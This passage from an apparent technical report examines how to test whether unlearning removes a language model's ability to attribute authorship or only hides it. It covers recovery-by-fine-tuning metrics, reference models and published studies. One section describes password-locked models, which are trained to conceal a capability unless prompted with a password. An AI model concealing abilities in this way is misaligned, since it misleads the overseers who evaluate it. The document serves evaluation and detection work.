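Suppose a model named the right author for 60% of texts originally, 5% after unlearning and 50% after fine-tuning. It lost 55 percentage points and regained 45, so its recovery share is 82%. In the Zephyr experiment, by the same formula, fine-tuning on ten examples of other material recovered 92% of the loss from RMU, 80% from refusal training and 66% from NPO.

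Deeb and Roger instead divide the treated model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This ratio includes accuracy that the treated model never lost. If the original scores 80% before and after fine-tuning and the treated model starts at 30%, a ratio of 88% corresponds to a recovery share of 81%. Their measure has the advantage that the original model is fine-tuned too, since practice with the question format can raise that model's score. A tester who finds such an increase should use the higher score as $a_0$.

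The recovery share is unreliable when unlearning had little effect. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ran many combinations of unlearning methods and settings, mostly on paper abstracts and computer code that a model had learned. In one combination, unlearning lowered accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 78.9% to 77.6%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 83.8%, which would be a recovery share of 477%. A report should always give the three accuracies along with the share.

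Even a plausible recovery share can mislead without a reference model, which never saw the authors and gets the same fine-tuning. In the earlier example, the treated model went from 5% to 50%, and its recovery share is 82% regardless of how the reference model scores. If the reference model ends at 6%, the fine-tuning taught almost nothing about the test authors, and the treated model's 44-point lead must come from information in its weights. If the reference model ends at 45%, the treated model leads by only 5 points, and most of its apparent recovery was probably new learning.

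The tester can also calculate how much of the original model's advantage over the reference model survives. With $r_f$ for the reference model's accuracy after fine-tuning, that is

$$\frac{a_f - r_f}{a_0 - r_f},$$

or 81% in the first case and 33% in the second. The 33% rests on a difference of 5 points out of 15, so it would need a large test to be worth much. With two runs of 157 questions each, Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in a single accuracy at up to 5.5 points either way.

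### Testing recognition from memory

The design also suits recognition from memory, with authors in place of facts. The tester takes the target authors whom the original model could name and randomly splits them into two groups. Fine-tuning uses signed texts by one group, and the test uses unsigned texts by the other.

| Authors | In the unlearning data | In the fine-tuning data | What their test scores show |
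|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning group | Yes | Yes | Whether the fine-tuning worked at all |
| Test group | Yes | No | Whether hidden links have returned |
| Writers the developer never targeted | No | No | Whether fine-tuning changes naming in general |

The fine-tuning data contains neither the names nor the writing of bloggers in the test group, so fine-tuning cannot teach the model which writing is theirs. If the model fails to name a test blogger before fine-tuning but succeeds afterwards, the link between her name and her writing was most likely already in the weights.

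The separation between the fine-tuning and test groups has to be stricter than a split by name. A signed post by someone in the fine-tuning group might quote a blogger in the test group, reply to her by name or mention what she writes about. She might also have a second pseudonym that landed in the fine-tuning group. Running the same fine-tuning on a reference model can reveal such leaks, since its accuracy on the test group should barely change without them. The reference model also shows how many names anyone could deduce from the content of the texts. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, which excludes a post in which the writer mentions her town, job and latest book.

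If the test offers a list of candidates, everyone on it should come from the test group. Otherwise the model could find the right name by ruling out the fine-tuning authors.

In open-world naming, a model fine-tuned on 200 named authors may start to answer with those names whatever the text, which would lower its accuracy on all other authors. The tester can check how many of the wrong answers are names from the fine-tuning data. If most are, less training or a larger and more varied group of authors might give a fairer result.

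A developer who honours individual requests will try to remove certain writers while keeping the rest, and a model might hide each one separately. Deeb and Roger built an artificial case of this kind. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was right 98% of the time. They then trained only the second half to unlearn some people's birthdays and keep other people's, so the information was certainly still in the first half. Accuracy was 35% for the unlearned birthdays and 82% for the others. Fine-tuning on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%. It's encouraging that recovery worked even with such selective hiding, although the researchers say it is unclear how well this transfers to more natural cases.

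Which authors end up in the fine-tuning group may affect the result. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details, such as contact details from emails at the energy company Enron and the birthplaces of invented authors. The tests assumed, realistically, that a developer can find only part of the private data, and measured how forgetting spreads to the rest. It spread most to details that had changed the model's weights in similar directions during training (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation was weaker for similarity in the model's activations (0.36) and near zero for whether two people had emailed each other (−0.04).

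If authors behave like this, a tester can't tell from genre or social circle which writers will recover together. It would be safer to repeat the test with several random splits and report the spread. Chen and colleagues call the recovery rate unstable and sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning samples. They prefer to measure how far the log-probability of a private detail drops from the original model to the unlearned one. That measure is steadier but doesn't show whether the ability can be recovered, because a model can assign a name a much lower probability and still have the information needed to restore it.

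### Testing the comparison of supplied texts

Comparing supplied texts is a skill, and practice on some authors can improve a model's performance on others. After training on a few thousand pairs of texts labelled "same author" or "different authors", almost any capable model should get better at judging new pairs. A rise from 5% to 50% on unfamiliar writers would therefore not show that the treated model had kept any of the ability. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover capabilities such as coding for the same reason, since it is hard to split a skill into two halves that don't help each other.

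The speed at which a treated model relearns authorship attribution can be evidence that it kept some of the ability. If it regains its old accuracy after 20 labelled pairs and a reference model needs 2,000, the treated model almost certainly had a head start. Any pretrained reference model will have some of this skill, so a tester might have to use one of similar size that happens to be bad at it, and such a model may be slower at learning everything. To check, the tester can teach both models a task that neither has seen, such as sorting texts by an arbitrary rule. If they learn it at about the same rate but the treated model learns to compare authors a hundred times faster, general learning speed does not explain the difference.

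Fine-tuning on unrelated text avoids much of this difficulty. A few hundred encyclopaedia paragraphs, with no questions about authorship, should teach a model very little about comparing styles. If the treated model's skill returns after such training, it must have been hidden. The prediction that a hidden skill will return comes from the experiments on hazardous knowledge, where training on unrelated data was often enough to restore the knowledge. The tester learns much less if the skill doesn't return.

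### Curves over examples and training steps

A single recovery score depends on how much fine-tuning the tester did. In the invented example below, the tester fine-tunes the model on signed posts by the target authors and tests it on new posts by the same people. This measures how much fine-tuning is needed to restore the ability, including any needed for what the model has to learn again.

| Signed posts per author | Treated model A | Treated model B | Reference model |
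|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 48% | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | 56% | 22% | 21% |
| 20 | 59% | 44% | 45% |
| 100 | 60% | 58% | 58% |

The three models are nearly equal with 100 posts per author, so testing only at that size would miss the difference that appears with fewer posts. To reach 45%, model A needs at most one post per author and the reference model needs 20. Shah and colleagues define removal by the ratio of the resources the two models need, which is at most 0.05 here. Model B needs about as many posts as the reference model, so its ratio is close to 1. The ability was therefore only suppressed in model A, while model B behaves as though it had lost it.

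Xu, Yue and colleagues found that models consistently recovered fastest when trained on the removed material itself, and more slowly when trained on related or unrelated material. This is partly to be expected, because training on the removed material would also teach it to a model that had never learned it. The fastest curve is therefore the hardest to interpret without a reference model. A careful tester would plot separate curves for the target authors' own texts, texts by other target authors and unrelated prose.

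The tester should plot a separate curve of accuracy against the number of training steps, because training on ten examples once is a different treatment from training on them 50 times. Deeb and Roger measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, at six learning rates, and reported the best result. Such a wide search makes recovery less likely to fail merely because of a poor setting. It also inflates the score a little, since the best of 36 noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance. The tester should run the same search on the reference model. Better still, the tester can choose the settings on a third group of authors and use the test group only once.

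Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model unless the developer offers fine-tuning, and even then the developer might restrict the data or the settings. Anthropic could test Opus 4.8 by fine-tuning it on other writers whom Opus 4.7 recognised and then checking whether it names Stevens.

### When the ability does not return

If fine-tuning quickly restores the ability while a reference model does not improve, that is strong evidence that the ability was only suppressed. A failure to restore it is much weaker evidence of removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mainly gradient-based methods, concludes that none of the families it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. When the ability does not return, the first explanation to consider is therefore that the test was inadequate.

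The fine-tuning may have been too light. After fine-tuning on ten examples of other material, the NPO version of Zephyr regained only 66% of what it had lost, but with 1,000 examples it regained everything. A tester who stopped at ten would have concluded that the treatment had removed a third of the knowledge.

The fine-tuning data may also have been the wrong kind. Xu, Yue and colleagues describe a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting with little collateral damage. Their method, which changed only the most influential weights, lowered accuracy on the removed material from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it to 31.5%. In a second version, fine-tuning on material the model was meant to keep raised it from 37.8% to 46.9%. By the formula above, the recovery shares are 7% and 22%. But the researchers deliberately left the removed material out of the fine-tuning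 data in these runs, and in their main experiments a tenth of that material had been enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the material to keep had also fallen, by 14 points in the first version and 10 in the second, so the collateral damage was not negligible.

The format of the fine-tuning data also affects how much is recovered. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on raw text recovered more than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, by about 5% on average for ordinary RMU. For authorship, a tester could try fine-tuning on both questions with answers ("who wrote this?") and plain posts with a byline.

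Qian and colleagues also designed an unlearning method based on how recovery tests work. They suspect that ordinary unlearning adds one shared mechanism that blocks all the unwanted material, so fine-tuning on any part of it removes the block for everything. Their method instead unlearns the material in stages. With three groups of facts, it first unlearns group A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. This is intended to create several separate blocks, some covering only part of the material.

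The first test of layered unlearning used a toy problem in which a small classifier had to forget two groups of point clusters, A and B. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but from 1% to only 30% after layered unlearning. The method protected only A, since retraining on A still brought accuracy on B back to 96%. Language models treated with a layered version of RMU showed the same pattern, and fine-tuning on the group unlearned first recovered more than fine-tuning on the group unlearned last.

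A developer could produce something similar by accident. Suppose writers ask for removal month by month, and each new round of unlearning covers everyone who has asked so far while preserving everyone else. The January writers would then be under more layers of unlearning than the June writers. If the tester fine-tunes only on the June writers, the ability to identify the January writers might stay hidden and appear to have been removed. Drawing the fine-tuning writers from every round, or testing every combination of rounds, would reduce that risk. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the general weakness that their test may not find facts that are each hidden in a different place in the model.

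Some treatments aim to resist fine-tuning. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, train a model until its activations for toxic and harmless continuations are hard to tell apart. They report that toxicity then did not return under fine-tuning that undid other methods. They used small models of at most 2 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, so they did not test resistance to larger amounts of toxic data. Toxicity is also a tendency in how a model writes, which may respond differently to fine-tuning than stored knowledge does.

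An earlier method of this type adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning has little to build on. It looked less robust when Deeb and Roger tried many more learning rates and training lengths than usual and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that another resistant method fails against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A recovery test should therefore include at least one full fine-tuning run and one parameter-efficient run.

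The last possibility is that the model is too damaged to learn. Xu, Yue and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive removal requests on Yi-6B, an open-weight model, at three learning rates. They then fine-tuned each version on all the removed material. The original model scored 78.9% on that material and 65.5% on the material meant to be kept.

| Learning rate | Removed material, after unlearning | Kept material, after unlearning | Removed material, after fine-tuning | Kept material, after fine-tuning |
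|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

All three versions looked ruined after unlearning, but fine-tuning restored two of them almost completely. Their scores on the kept material are more telling because the fine-tuning data did not include it. The model must have retained that material through the collapse. Prompting methods and compressing the weights had failed to restore models in this state, so a tester who relied on those would have concluded that the damage was permanent.

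The third version never recovered, and its results on the kept material show that the treatment had destroyed the model. Its recovery share on the removed material was 3%, so a test on that material alone would have made it look like the best removal of the three. Its activations were a warning sign even before fine-tuning, since they had moved on average about 12 times as far from the original model's as those of the version trained at the middle rate.

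Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, offer another way to spot such a model, one that needs no fine-tuning. They measure how sensitive the model's predictions on a text are to small changes in each weight, and how much that sensitivity shifts during unlearning. They calculate the shift for the removed material, for closely related material that should stay and for general text. If the shift for general text is at least three quarters as large as the other two, they class the treatment as globally destructive. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, they class it as a "no-op", meaning that it hardly changed the model.

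Three of the methods that Ataee and Triantafillou applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were no-ops. Another method, RMU, shifted the material to be removed by 7.1%, related material by almost as much (6.0%) and general text by only 0.2%. For an author, these three kinds of text could be her own posts, posts by others in the same forum, and encyclopaedia articles. If the treatment is globally destructive, a failed recovery test probably reflects damage to the model. If it is a no-op but the model no longer names her, even after fine-tuning, something is probably wrong with the fine-tuning. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that even a large shift does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

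The most direct check for general damage is to fine-tune both the treated model and the reference model on signed posts by writers neither has encountered. If the treated model learns these new names as quickly as the reference model, general damage doesn't explain its slowness with the target authors. If it learns the new names much more slowly, the recovery test provides little evidence about what the treatment removed.

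## Trials on models whose training history is known

Naming tests, probes and recovery tests can all lead to a wrong judgement about whether the ability is gone. Linear probes, for example, missed knowledge that RMU had left behind. A tester can learn how often a method is wrong only by trying it on models for which the answer is already known. Nobody seems to have built such models for authorship attribution, but several groups have built them for facts and skills.

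### Invented authors and a retrained reference

The best-known models of this kind were fine-tuned on facts about authors rather than on their writing. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, on topics such as birthplace, parents' jobs and book titles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model, on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these people don't exist, the models could not have learned about them anywhere else, so the researchers could make a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors.

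For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, they compare the probabilities of wrong and right answers, adjusted for length:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded right answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}.$$

The right answer is reworded because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording. If a model retains the information that an invented author writes historical fiction, it gives that answer a higher probability than "romance", so the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's is low.

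The unlearned model and the reference model each produce one ratio per question, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two sets. Let $F_U(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ be the shares of the unlearned and reference models' ratios that are no higher than $x$. The test finds the largest gap between them and converts it into a p-value, which for $n$ questions is roughly

$$D = \max_x \left|F_U(x) - F_R(x)\right|, \qquad p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

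A p-value below 0.05 means the unlearned model still differs detectably from one that never learned about the authors. None of the four unlearning methods scored above 0.05 when there were two authors to forget. Some did when there were more authors, but only by ruining the model's other abilities.

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on what the model has kept. Maini and colleagues also compared the reference model with a model that had learned about all the authors and forgotten none. The last column below is calculated from their p-values.

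| Authors left out of the reference model | Questions | p-value | Implied gap $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.000000000000005 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000000000000000001 | 0.33 |

The first row has the widest gap but by far the weakest evidence of a difference. With 40 questions, any gap up to about 0.30 passes the test, so an unlearned model could keep two thirds of the original gap and still seem to have forgotten both authors. With 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10.

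The test can also wrongly indicate that forgetting failed. Maini and colleagues compared reference models with the original Llama 2, which had never seen any of the invented authors. Neither model knew the answers, but the p-values were 0.003 with 20 authors left out, 0.03 with ten and 0.17 with two. The first two results would count as failed forgetting at the usual threshold, probably because the reference models had practised the question format on the other invented authors. A reference model for attribution should therefore get the same training as the treated model, except for the target authors' texts.

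Researchers still use these invented authors. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on them. They found that some, including RMU, made models forget thoroughly, but the models then gave answers abnormal enough for an outsider to notice that something had been deleted. A model that had never learned the material would not stand out in this way.

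These experiments cannot validate a test of authorship attribution, because GPT-4 wrote every text and the 200 authors have no styles of their own. A model could forget all their birthplaces and book titles and still identify who wrote a text as well as it did before. The models also learned about the authors only in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned this way are easier to erase.

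### Models that hide an ability by design

A tester also needs models in which the ability is certainly present but doesn't show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In coding, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers could enter the password to confirm that the ability had survived, then test whether fine-tuning restored it without the password.

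Training on very little data usually restored the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to restore most of it. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer. An author's name is also a very short answer, so a recovery test that trains on a handful of signed texts could fail to reveal an attribution ability the model still has.

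Poor examples limited how much of the hidden ability the researchers could recover, however many examples they used. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often well short of its hidden ability. A tester who can't get reliable bylines may face the same limit.

Fine-tuning on one locked subject, such as one branch of mathematics, generally unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective. In Łucki and colleagues' results, by contrast, ten examples of unrelated material undid most of the unlearning. So if fine-tuning on unrelated text fails to restore authorship attribution, a tester should still try texts by some of the target authors before concluding that the ability is gone.

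A password lock may be easier to undo than other kinds of hiding. In a toy task with very small networks, unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it in fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a password is a simple rule, while whether a real model hides an ability might depend on context in more complicated ways. A recovery test that fails on password-locked models is inadequate, but one that succeeds on them could still miss an ability hidden by other means.

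### Models that never learned a subject

A tester also needs a model that certainly lacks the ability, and the surest way to get one is to keep the relevant material out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology with potentially dangerous uses. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some after filters had removed up to about 9% of the documents. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did no better than chance on questions about the subject when the researchers scored each possible answer separately.

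The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for as many as 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than earlier safeguards applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text was more useful for telling removal from suppression. It did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a treatment applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted material. In these trials, the recovery test with unrelated text therefore classified both kinds of model correctly.

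The filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Likewise, a model should be able to match a blogger's posts to samples supplied in the prompt without having seen her work in training.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to remove questions that a model could answer without any knowledge. On the original four-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. A list of candidate authors may have a similar flaw, for instance if the true author is usually the most famous. A tester can check for this by giving the model the list without the text.

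Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models against a subject, medicine, during pretraining. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it could predict new PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens this took.

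| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Filtering withstood about 300 million tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' study but only 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. Much of the difference probably comes from how they measured recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical text, which can improve as soon as the model picks up the format and vocabulary of medical papers. A recovery test for attribution should therefore score the names a model gives, because its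 ability to predict an author's prose could return much sooner.

The last column also complicates the ratio that defines removal. A ratio of 1 should mean that the ability is gone, but the largest suppressed model has a ratio of about 20 when the filtered model is the reference. The filtered model may have learned some medicine from documents that the filter missed, which would make it too easy to teach. Or suppression may have made the other model slower to learn the subject. At the smallest size, suppression increased the fine-tuning needed even when the medical documents stayed in the training data. A tester who treats every high ratio as removal may therefore be wrong, because suppression can also slow recovery. Even the 2.09 million tokens were only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model from a single random starting point.

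### Four models for authorship attribution

A tester could combine these designs into a trial for attribution. They could recruit 200 little-known writers who agree to take part, check that the starting model can't name any of them, and give each an invented byline. The writing styles would be real, but no other text could link them to the invented names. The tester would then randomly choose 100 of the writers as targets and make four models.

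The tester trains the first model on signed texts by all 200 writers. The second gets the same training, except that the tester replaces the targets' texts with texts on similar subjects, written and signed by unrelated people. The third is a copy of the first that the tester trains to refuse requests to name the targets. The fourth is a copy of the first that the tester treats with an unlearning method.

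Ideally, a tester would add the texts to the pretraining data. *Hubble* (2025) shows that this is practical for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Its models come in pairs that differ only in the passages inserted into one model's pretraining data. Some of the smaller models received these passages only during certain periods of training. A tester could do the same to see whether authors learned early are harder to unlearn.

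| Test on the target authors | Trained with them | Trained without them | Taught to refuse | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world naming | Names many | Names almost none | Declines | Names almost none, whether the link is gone or hidden |
| Closed set of names | Well above chance | Chance | Declines; well above chance if it answers | Chance if gone; often above or suspiciously below it if hidden |
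| Matching to samples without bylines | Good | Nearly as good | Good, unless the refusals spread | Nearly as good |
| Effect of the byline on the probability of a text | Clear rise | No rise | Clear rise | No rise if gone |
| Probe that matches texts to bylines | Above chance | Chance | Above chance | Chance if gone |
| Fine-tuning on 50 targets, testing on the other 50 | Good from the start | Stays near zero | Returns quickly | Stays near zero if gone; probably returns if hidden |

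The last column lists alternatives because the tester knows how the fourth model was made but not what the unlearning did to it. The tester can use the first three models to find out which tests to trust, then apply those tests to the fourth. If a test doesn't distinguish the second model from the third, the tester can't use it to distinguish removal from suppression.

To make the trial stricter, the tester should also train a copy of the second model to refuse, because refusals alone could identify the third model. A good test must distinguish the two refusing models, only one of which ever learned to identify the authors. The tester could also replace ordinary refusal training with a password lock, then use the password to confirm that the training hid the ability without destroying it.

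### Estimating false verdicts

Testing a measure on one model that was trained on the relevant material and one that wasn't gives only one result for each kind of model. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used larger groups of models to check twelve measures of forgetting. They fine-tuned 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on facts about 20 of the invented authors, in formats ranging from biographies to questions and answers. They trained another 30 versions on similar data without those facts. A good measure should score the first group higher.

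One popular measure, ROUGE, counts the words that a model's answer shares with the right answer. Given one model from each group, it ranked the pair correctly only 79% of the time. An answer can share many words with the right answer and still get the one important fact wrong. A naming test that gave credit for a matching first name would have a similar fault.

These groups include models that retain the facts and models that never learned them, but not the hardest case, models that retain the facts but don't reveal them. A measure could therefore score perfectly and still misclassify every model that refuses to answer as one that never learned the facts. Dorna and colleagues partly address this by retraining unlearned models on the forgotten facts, and by storing the weights at lower precision, to see whether the knowledge returns. Lee and colleagues apply the same checks to 20 measures,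 and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that also process images.

For attribution, the tester would repeat the trial many times with new random starting points and a new random choice of targets. Two error rates matter:

$$\text{false removal rate} = \frac{\text{refusing models judged to have lost the ability}}{\text{all refusing models}}$$

$$\text{false suppression rate} = \frac{\text{models trained without the targets but judged to be hiding them}}{\text{all models trained without the targets}}$$

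The tester should leave models that name authors openly out of the false removal rate, because they are too easy to classify and would make the test look better than it is. The tester should also set each verdict's threshold on one batch of models and measure the error rates on another. With only 30 refusing models, the estimate is rough. If the tester wrongly judges three of them to have lost the ability, the measured false removal rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from 2% to 27%.

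The reliability of a removal verdict also depends on how often unlearning works. If unlearning succeeds in ten of 100 attempts, a test that correctly passes nine of those ten and has a false removal rate of 10% will also pass nine of the 90 failures. Half of its 18 removal verdicts will then be wrong. The evidence so far suggests that unlearning rarely succeeds fully, so a claim of removal needs a test with a very low false removal rate.

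### What small models leave open

A small model may never acquire attribution ability. Stropkay and colleagues found that tiny networks can learn an author's style well enough to attribute the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as scholars now do, although it first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. But each of those networks learned from one author and never had to produce a name. In Hicke and Mimno's tests, a model with about 3 billion parameters named almost no authors before fine-tuning. The tester should therefore start by comparing the first two of the four models. If the one trained with the targets names no more of them than the one trained without them, the trial can't validate anything, and the tester needs a larger model or more texts per author.

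Results can also change with model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppression tripled the fine-tuning needed in the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 in the largest, while RMU increased it by less than half at every size. An error rate measured at 1 billion parameters may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

With invented bylines, other people's texts can't reveal who the targets are, but real removal requests involve real names. A model trained without a blogger's own posts may still learn to recognise some of her work from other people's replies and quotations. If so, a treated model that matched it would also still recognise some of her work. The tester could measure this effect by comparing how often the model trained without her posts names her with how often it names equally prolific writers who are entirely absent from the data.

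### Substitutes for a retrained reference

The largest models have no exact reference to compare against. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining such a model from scratch is generally infeasible and that outside auditors can't get the training data. Some developers could save copies of a model as they add data, then restart training from a copy made before the unwanted texts were added. But Qiu and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind mostly cover training after pretraining, which is too late for writers the model learned about during pretraining.

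A model trained before the writer began publishing is easier to find. Its training data contains none of her work, but it is probably weaker in general, so the newer model could do better even if it retained nothing about her. The tester can correct for this by comparing the two models on writers who appear in neither model's training data.

Another approach tests the same model on authors it has never seen. The tester finds people who began publishing after the treated model's training ended, teaches the model to identify their writing, and records how many signed posts per person this takes. The tester then repeats the process for the target authors. If the model needs 20 posts for each new author but only one for each target, it almost certainly retained some information about the targets. Both measurements come from the same weights, so a general loss of learning ability should affect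 both groups.

The targets and the new writers have to be similar in genre, subject and distinctiveness, which is difficult to arrange. New writers are more likely to use AI, which can make their styles less distinctive. Some apparently new writers have already published for years under another name. The model's training data may also cover the targets' subjects better than the new writers' more recent ones. A stated cutoff may not cover all of a model's training, so the safest choice for Opus 4.8 would be people who first published after its release.

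A developer can run a better test by planning it before pretraining. It could commission texts from several hundred writers, publish none of them, and randomly choose half of the writers to include in the training data with their bylines. After pretraining, it would apply the same unlearning to the included writers as to people who ask for removal. Results for the excluded writers would show how the same model performs on writers it was never trained on, and the random selection makes the two groups comparable. The developer would have to include each chosen writer's texts about as often as a typical blogger's work appears in the data, because a writer whose texts appear only once may be easier to unlearn than one whose posts other sites have copied for years.
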